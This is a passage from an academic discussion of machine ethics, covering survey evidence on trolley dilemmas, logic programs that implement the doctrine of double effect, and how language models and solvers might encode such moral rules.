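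Another pair of cases is hard to handle with the programs. The agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in the way. In one version the agent collides with him while running, and in the other the agent has to push him aside. The man falls to his death in both. The average ratings were 6.25 for the collision and 4.98 for the push.

The man's death doesn't help to save anyone in either version. If he had survived the fall, the agent would still have reached the switch, so a program that tests whether the death was needed would classify it as a side effect both times. Greene and his co-authors classed the push as an intended harm because the agent has to make a separate, harmful movement. They acknowledge that, strictly speaking, only the push is necessary, not the harm, and that someone could say the same about the standard footbridge case. This is the closeness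 problem again, and the ratings don't solve it because they don't show whether people object to the death or to the push.

### Whether people reason by the principle

People can give verdicts that fit a principle without using it. Hauser and colleagues asked people who had permitted the switch and forbidden the push to explain the difference. They set a very low standard, accepting any correct factual difference between the cases that the person offered as a reason, but only 30% of the 330 usable explanations met it. Other participants wrote that it was a gut feeling, or defended one verdict by counting lives and the other by saying that killing is wrong.

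To find enough people who judged the loop and man-in-front cases differently, the researchers had to contact participants again, on average 20 weeks later. Of the 23 usable explanations they collected, three were sufficient. In the study by Cushman and colleagues, 81% of people's explanations for judging a harmful action worse than a harmful omission were sufficient, compared with 32% of their explanations for judging means and side effects differently. In 17% of the explanations about means and side effects, people denied any moral difference between two cases they had just rated differently.

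Mikhail (2007, *Universal moral grammar*) thinks moral judgment works much like grammar, which people use correctly without being able to state its rules. On his account, people have tacit knowledge of two legal rules, double effect and a prohibition of intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact with another person. This would explain both the verdicts and people's poor explanations of them. He describes the overall evidence for an innate moral faculty as modest.

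The rule about battery also gives programmers a reason to test whether the trolley had to hit the man rather than whether he had to die. Pereira and Saptawijaya's counterfactual program tests whether it had to hit him.

Cushman and Young (2011) offer evidence for another explanation. They found that the distinction between means and side effects also affects how people represent actions in nonmoral terms, and that it seems to influence moral judgment through these representations. If so, people's verdicts could fit the doctrine of double effect even if nobody has a moral rule like it.

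This matters more to a programmer who wants the program to explain its verdicts in terms its users would recognise than to one who only wants the right verdicts. An explanation that cites the means condition gives a reason that most people in these studies failed to produce, although they might accept it once they heard it.

### Side effects that people call intentional

Programs with an intention condition face a different difficulty. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*, Joshua Knobe (2003) gave some people in a Manhattan park a story in which the chairman of a company learns that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of these readers, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment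 intentionally. Other people read a version in which the programme would help the environment, and only 23% of them said he had helped it intentionally.

The harm and the help are both side effects, and the chairman is equally indifferent to each. Knobe's result therefore suggests that people's moral view of an effect influences whether they call it intentional. Double-effect programs do the reverse and use intention to determine permissibility. If a programmer used people's opinions about which harms are intentional as input, some of the moral judgment would already be in the data.

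A defender of double effect can reply that harming something intentionally is not the same as intending to harm it. The chairman harms the environment intentionally because he knowingly goes ahead, but his aim is profit. The distinction is reasonable, and philosophers had drawn it before Knobe's experiment. It means that the label `i_kill`, which stands for an "intentional" killing in the ACORDA programs, has a technical meaning. Some people might well say that a bystander who knowingly diverts a trolley onto a man kills him intentionally, and still think that the bystander is permitted to do it.

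### Verdicts from language models

Researchers have put similar dilemmas to language models. In the most direct test, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) generated stories in which a harm was either a necessary means or a side effect. Human participants and two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, rated the harmful action as less permissible and more intended when the harm was a means. Those models are now several generations old, and their agreement with the human participants does not show how they reached their ratings.

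More recent work varies other factors. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 stories in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model has to choose whom to save. They sorted the models' reasons into 16 types, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable. None of the 16 concerns using someone as a means, and the stories did not call for such a reason, because saving some people never requires using another person's body.

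The study found that models tended to appeal to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, but appealed more to outcomes when they chose first and explained afterwards. A model's explanation of its verdict may therefore be a poor guide to whether it follows double effect, as people's explanations were in the earlier surveys.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas about breaking moral rules. In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. They then changed the context, for example by making the hostages the agent's own family, but the killing remained a means in every version. Most changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

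They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. People responded most to changes in personal relationships, while most models responded more to a reminder of the good consequences. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether the same changes of context would affect its answers. For example, GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas and OpenHermes on only 35%, but OpenHermes responded more like people to added consequences and emotion. Similarly, a logic program may give the expected verdict on six trolley cases, but this is little evidence of what it would do if someone changed the story.

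### Judging robots by a different standard

The surveys described so far all concern human agents. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues told people about a runaway train in a coal mine. Either a repairman or a repair robot could divert it away from four miners and onto one. People expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the repairman to, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't.

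Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report the same asymmetry in three further studies. People blamed robots more for doing nothing than for sacrificing one person, but blamed humans more for the sacrifice. When a robot looked more human, people judged it more like they judged a human.

These results count against one of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's arguments for double effect, that people will expect machines to handle moral dilemmas as humans do. But the coal mine is a switch case, and the results suggest that people want the robot to divert the train, which double effect permits but does not require. They do not show that people would want it to push a man off a footbridge.

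People consider victims' innocence, not just their number, when they judge whom a robot rescues. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who had caused the accident, whereas a program that only counted lives would have the robot rescue the two.

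### From verdicts to rules for machines

A machine designed to copy human verdicts as closely as possible would have to open a trapdoor under a man more readily than it would push him. Greene thinks hardly anyone would defend this difference on reflection. He writes that if a friend phoned from the tracks to ask for moral advice, you probably wouldn't ask whether the friend would have to push someone or could use a switch.

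Most programmers would leave personal force out, and none of the double-effect programs includes it. But leaving it out means deciding which human verdicts deserve to be copied, and the surveys provide no standard for that. Anyone who keeps the distinction between means and side effects needs a moral argument for it, such as Quinn's about using people.

Greene suspects that our sensitivity to this distinction also reflects the limits of our minds rather than a deep moral truth. Sinhababu (2013) argues that we imagine intended harms more vividly than foreseen ones, so intended harms seem worse than they are. These arguments also need moral premises, since, as Greene acknowledges, psychology alone cannot tell us what we ought to do. Even if vividness explains why people object to the push, the man on the footbridge may still have a good complaint about being used.

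Double effect is also not fully independent of the ordinary verdicts it agrees with. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that many philosophers test their principles against intuitions about particular cases, and suggest that this may be an extension of how ordinary people rationalise their reactions. Where philosophers have revised double effect to fit the trolley cases, its agreement with most people about those cases is not separate evidence for it.

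## Whether written rules can serve outside test cases

The double-effect programs described so far have all run on cases that their designers wrote by hand. Most of these cases have two or three possible actions, and the program is given the exact effects of each. In a hospital or on a battlefield, there are more possible actions, and their effects are not known exactly in advance.

### Counting and checking ethical machines

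The 48 machines in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues are not all working systems. The survey included any design described in enough detail for someone else to build, as well as languages for writing down ethical cases. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) note in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* that the survey found few designs that deal with uncertainty.

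Researchers have tested some of these machines more formally. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its answers to dilemmas match those of an ethicist. The result depends on the ethicist, since an admirer of Thomson and a strict Catholic would grade answers to the loop case differently.

Another method is model checking, in which a computer goes through every possible run of a program. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot that can step in when a person walks towards danger and that ranks its options by Asimov's laws. The checker tried every way two or three options could compare under each law. It confirmed that the robot broke the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other option broke the first or second. Dennis and Fisher point out that this showed the robot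 applied its ranking correctly, but did not show that its users would want that ranking.

They also check particular scenarios. For the smart home that refused to evacuate its residents, they tried to verify that it would always evacuate them in a fire, whatever the time of day. Such a check would expose the failure at night even if nobody had thought about darkness, though someone would still have to think of fires.

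### The drone and the missile

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, took double effect to a military case. Their model describes a situation by a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as "the five are alive" and "the five are dead". A decision leads to an event, which changes some of the facts. The program sorts the resulting facts into positive and negative ones, and a decision is acceptable under double effect if it satisfies three rules:

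1. The decision is good or neutral in itself.
2. No negative fact leads to a positive one.
3. The negative facts are proportionate to the positive ones.

There is no rule about intention. Bonnemains and colleagues simply assume that the agent never wants anything negative to happen.

In the main example, an allied drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before it arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, but then the missile harms the civilians. The table gives the program's verdicts on this dilemma and on the footbridge case. The utilitarian verdicts on the drone are based on the assumption that people matter more than goods.

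| Decision | Utilitarian | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Let the trolley hit the five | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Fly the drone into the missile's path | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Carry on and destroy the launcher | unacceptable | acceptable | depends on how the program compares sets of facts |

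In the footbridge case, double effect permits neither option. Pushing the man breaks the first two rules, and doing nothing breaks the third, because five deaths are out of proportion to one man's survival. Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs always had watching as a permissible option, but Bonnemains and colleagues apply the same rules to inaction as to action. One response is to keep machines from acting where no option is clearly right, but Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that deciding not to act is also a moral decision.

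The verdict on the drone is harder to accept. The program forbids the drone to protect the civilians because the drone's destruction would be the means of protecting them. The program made the same mistake about the electricity in the smart home case. Bonnemains and colleagues note that double effect, as they model it, forbids self-sacrifice, and they ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

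### Who supplies the facts?

The drone's verdict follows from a single line, in which the programmers state that the destruction of the drone leads to the safety of the civilians. But the civilians are safe because something blocks the missile, and a drone that survived the impact would protect them just as well. If the programmers had listed the blocking as a separate fact, the loss of the drone would have been a side effect. (The same kind of edit makes it permissible to push the man off the footbridge.)

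The first practical objection to written rules is that someone has to supply the facts, the causal links and the moral values, and the verdict can depend on any of them. Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge that engineers choose and calibrate the sensors that supply the facts, and that no list of facts is complete. They also acknowledge that whether a decision is bad in itself can depend on its context. For example, reporting a neighbour to the authorities may be judged differently today than in 1945. They don't explain where the rankings of facts should come from, beyond suggesting that people set some of them and machines learn others.

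They defend formal models on the grounds that these at least show where such judgments enter, as the line about the drone's destruction does. They also suggest that a machine could present a human operator with arguments for and against each decision under several moral theories. That seems a more realistic use for the program, given that it forbade every option in the footbridge case.

Learning the rules from examples would reduce the amount of writing. Dyoub and colleagues gave their customer-service chatbot a few general rules and had it learn more detailed ones through inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for rules that fit labelled cases. In their worked example, a trainer enters a customer's question and the chatbot's answer, describes the answer, and says whether it was unethical. The learning then goes as follows:

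1. The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence. The trainer labels this unethical, and the program's first rule condemns every answer.
2. The trainer accepts an answer that has evidence behind it. The program narrows the rule to answers without evidence.
3. The chatbot tells a customer that she will get fat without the product. This plays on her emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical.
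4. The trainer accepts an answer that plays on emotions but spreads no false belief. The program adds a second rule.

It now has these two rules:

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_supportEvidence(X).
unethical(X) :- answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X).
```

Anyone can read the learned rules, and nobody had to write them, but the trainer still had to recognise a false belief and say so. The programmer also specifies in advance which terms a learned rule may contain. A program learning from trolley cases could therefore find a rule against harmful means only if its terms included "means" or others from which it could derive that concept. If it had "pushes" instead, it might learn a rule against pushing. That rule would fit the switch and footbridge cases equally well, but it would not cover Thomson's case in which someone wobbles a handrail to make the man fall.

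Dyoub and colleagues ran the system on a small set of examples and had not yet tried it in a real chat. Bonnemains and colleagues have a more general doubt about this kind of learning because it turns particular cases into universal rules. They think this is not always desirable in ethics, where so much depends on context.

### Uncertain outcomes

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilities to an older example in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and won't receive more for two hours. (This is Ramon Fraga Pereira, not the Luís Moniz Pereira of the trolley programs.) If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving both is 16%. If he takes insulin from his neighbour Carla's house without permission, his chance of surviving rises to 75%, but Carla has a 25% chance of dying.

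A program that gives each action one fixed outcome cannot represent this choice. Carla's death would be a side effect, because Hal needs only her insulin and would be no worse off if she had a spare supply. But taking the insulin is his means, and it exposes her to a 25% risk of death, so a double-effect program also has to decide whether that exposure is itself a harm.

A ban on causing harm will forbid almost everything if it counts any risk as a harm. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues report this objection from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, along with the usual remedy, which is to forbid an action only if the probability of breaking a rule exceeds some limit. There is no agreed way to set the limit. If it rises with the expected benefit, the ban starts to become the utilitarian weighing it was meant to rule out.

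Hansson's own proposal is hypothetical retrospection, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome. Suppose you can have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss and lose, you can still defend your choice, because you had a good chance of something much better than an apple. If you take the apple, you have no such defence for passing up the chance of the holiday.

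Kolker and colleagues turned this into a program. For each possible outcome, the program constructs an argument that the action leading to it was acceptable. An outcome of another action defeats this argument if two things are true:

1. The first outcome breaks a moral principle that the other outcome does not.
2. The first action had a greater probability of breaking that principle.

The program then chooses the action whose undefeated outcomes have the highest total probability.

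Kolker and colleagues use a university library system as their test case. A student starts revising the night before a test, and the system knows from other students' loans which book would help. Recommending it would raise his chance of passing from 30% to 54%, but would use the other students' data without their consent. Kolker and colleagues suggest that this violates double effect, because the misuse of the data is the means by which the student passes. Banning the misuse defeats every argument for recommending the book. The arguments for ignoring the book survive for the 30% of outcomes in which the student passes anyway, so the program ignores it.

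The procedure gives less help when a ban conflicts with a large, certain benefit. If a programmer described the footbridge case with a ban on using a death as a means and a separate principle of saving the most lives, pushing would certainly break the ban and watching would certainly break the other principle, so both actions would score zero. The 2025 version by Kolker and colleagues, which handles plans of several steps, lets the people responsible for a system rank its moral theories. This could break the tie, but someone would first have to decide whether the ban outranks saving the five lives, which is the question double effect was supposed to answer.

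### Weighing different kinds of harm

The proportion condition needs a way to compare a broken leg with a death, or a death with the loss of a factory. A single numerical scale makes this easy to program but gives odd results. Kolker and colleagues give the example of a scale that counts an injury as −10 and a death as −100, which makes ten injuries as bad as a death.

A verdict can also be an accident of the numbers, because the programmer invents the scale. In the library case, suppose that passing the test is worth 1 and that there is a 5% chance of the other students finding out about the use of their data. If discovery counts as −1, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, against 0.30 for ignoring it. If discovery counts as −5, recommending the book is worth 0.29, which is 0.01 less than ignoring it, so the program ignores it.

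In reply, Kolker and colleagues sort values into classes and let any value in a higher class outweigh everything in the classes below it. If death belongs to a higher class than injury, no number of injuries outweighs a death. But they acknowledge that a higher class then takes priority however unlikely its outcome is. Under their rules, a robot ambulance would not drive a patient with a broken leg to hospital if the trip added a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal accident.

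Bonnemains and colleagues avoid numbers altogether. The programmer states only whether one particular harm is proportionate to one particular good, and the program extends these judgments to whole sets of facts. They try two ways of doing this:

- Each harm must be proportionate to at least one of the goods.
- For each good, at least one of the harms must be proportionate to it.

In the drone dilemma, harm to the civilians is assumed to be proportionate to saving the factory but not to keeping the drone intact. Continuing to the launcher therefore passes the first test but fails the second.

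Neither test adds up the harms or the goods, and both give wrong results in simple variations. Under the first, a program that listed deaths one by one would let an agent kill ten people as a side effect of saving five, because each death is proportionate to saving five lives. Extra damage can make a plan pass the second test. If the drone also knocks over a fence on its way to the launcher, the previously rejected attack passes, because a broken fence is proportionate to every one of the goods.

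### Language models that write the logic

Large language models can do much of the work of describing a situation by translating an ordinary description into rules and facts. A program called a solver then runs these to derive the verdict. In an early system for moral explanations, described in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), GPT-3.5 predicts which moral norm an action violates and generates an explanation. If the solver can't derive the same violation from the explanation, the model supplies missing premises and revises its prediction.

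Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, applied a similar method to 103 short arguments, 47 of them typical of medical ethics. In one, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion is that you ought to treat him. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the premises, an explanation and the conclusion into formulas.
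2. A checker looks for errors in the notation and contradictions among the premises.
3. A theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion.
4. If it fails, the model sees where the proof broke down and revises the explanation, up to three times.

Farjami and colleagues compared four logics. GPT-4o did best with KD, reaching a valid proof in 78% of cases. KD is a simple logic of obligation in which whatever is obligatory is also permitted. Both models they tested struggled with ordinary first-order logic, which has no built-in notion of obligation. Errors in notation were more common with the other two logics, which are more elaborate and were designed for puzzles like Chisholm's about Jones and his neighbours.

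The system receives the verdict in advance and looks for premises that support it, so the 78% does not measure how often it reaches correct moral verdicts. In the fever case, the model using KD added the premise that if the benefit of treatment is the main consideration and the reason against it no longer applies, "you ought to give the treatment". This premise completes the proof by almost stating the conclusion. Nothing in the four steps would prevent a model from finding consistent premises for the opposite conclusion.

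The choice of formal language also matters for ordinary reasoning. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, had seven models translate logic puzzles into four languages. On average, the solver reached the right answer in 65% of cases with first-order logic and 54% with answer set programming. Much of this gap came from small models. One with eight billion parameters scored only 7% with answer set programming, while DeepSeek-R1, given room for long answers, scored 89%, slightly above its 85% with first-order logic.

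Real regulations are a harder test. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about American taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. A model can answer directly or write a program in Prolog, an older logic programming language, for a solver to run. The table shows some results on the hardest problems. The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last two give a score out of 100 that balances performance on "yes" and "no" cases.

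| Model and task | Answers directly | Writes Prolog | Writes Prolog after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, baggage fees | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, baggage fees | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| o3, amount of tax owed | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.1, housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, yes-or-no tax questions | 70.0 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Writing Prolog greatly improved the models' answers on baggage fees once they had seen examples, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 much worse at yes-or-no tax questions. These models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the kinds of error are more informative. Dou and colleagues examined problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt, so taking a vote among repeated translations would not have corrected them. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying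 the wrong rule. In calculating tax owed, the most common error was recording the wrong facts, such as who depended on whom.

Newer language models can write a whole set of rules from scratch. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026) gave each model an empty file, a solver, 100 example questions about pictures and an hour to write rules, run them on the examples and revise them. On new questions about photographs, the rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave correct answers 93% to 99% of the time, compared with 77.5% for an existing set written by hand. GPT-5's rules were correct only 42% of the time, mostly because they often produced no answer.

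This weakens the objection that writing the rules takes too much labour. But the models had correct answers to check their rules against, and the datasets supplied a correct description of every picture. Doing the same for ethics would need a similar collection of cases with agreed verdicts. Most of the few errors that remained for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 were rules that ran properly but gave the wrong answer.

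### Double effect with a language model

No published system appears to combine a language model and a solver to apply double effect. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a related design that surrounds a neural agent with symbolic moral rules. In its example, a patient tells a therapy chatbot that he is going to the park to hurt himself and asks it not to intervene. The moral rules determine which kinds of response are permissible, and the neural part chooses among them, taking into account how real the danger is. A separate guard checks that each specific action, such as calling a phone number, is permissible before the chatbot takes it. The guard may still need a neural network to interpret the situation.

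A double-effect version would depend on that interpretation even more. Suppose a failing generator can no longer power two hospital wards. Five patients in ward A need ventilators, and so does one patient in ward B. The control system can cut the power to ward B to keep ward A running. A language model reads the staff's description and writes:

```
saved(ward_a) :- cut_power(ward_b).
dead(patient_b) :- cut_power(ward_b).
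```

The solver blocks the death, finds that ward A would still be saved and classifies the death as a side effect. Since cutting the power saves five people and kills one, the program permits it. The table shows what happens if the language model makes a mistake.

| Mistake by the language model | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| It would wrongly conclude from these two rules that the death is a means | derives the correct verdict from the rules |
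| It leaves out a bracket | reports an error and gives no verdict |
| It writes `saved(ward_a) :- dead(patient_b).` | classifies the death as a means and forbids cutting the power |
| It overlooks the patient in ward B | finds no harm and permits cutting the power |
| It reports one patient in ward B when there are ten | permits cutting the power, because five is more than one |

The solver eliminates the first mistake, which is a gain because a language model reasoning in prose can start from the right facts and still reach the wrong conclusion. It also exposes the second mistake. For the other three, it derives valid conclusions from a wrong account of who is harmed and by what.

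The overlooked patient is the most worrying of these, because under negation as failure the program assumes that a patient missing from its facts will not be harmed. Requiring proof that every patient is safe would help only if the list of patients were complete, so the hospital would do better to take that list from its own records than from the language model. A nurse could also check the two lines above in a few seconds and notice a missing patient, which she could not do from the system's verdict alone.
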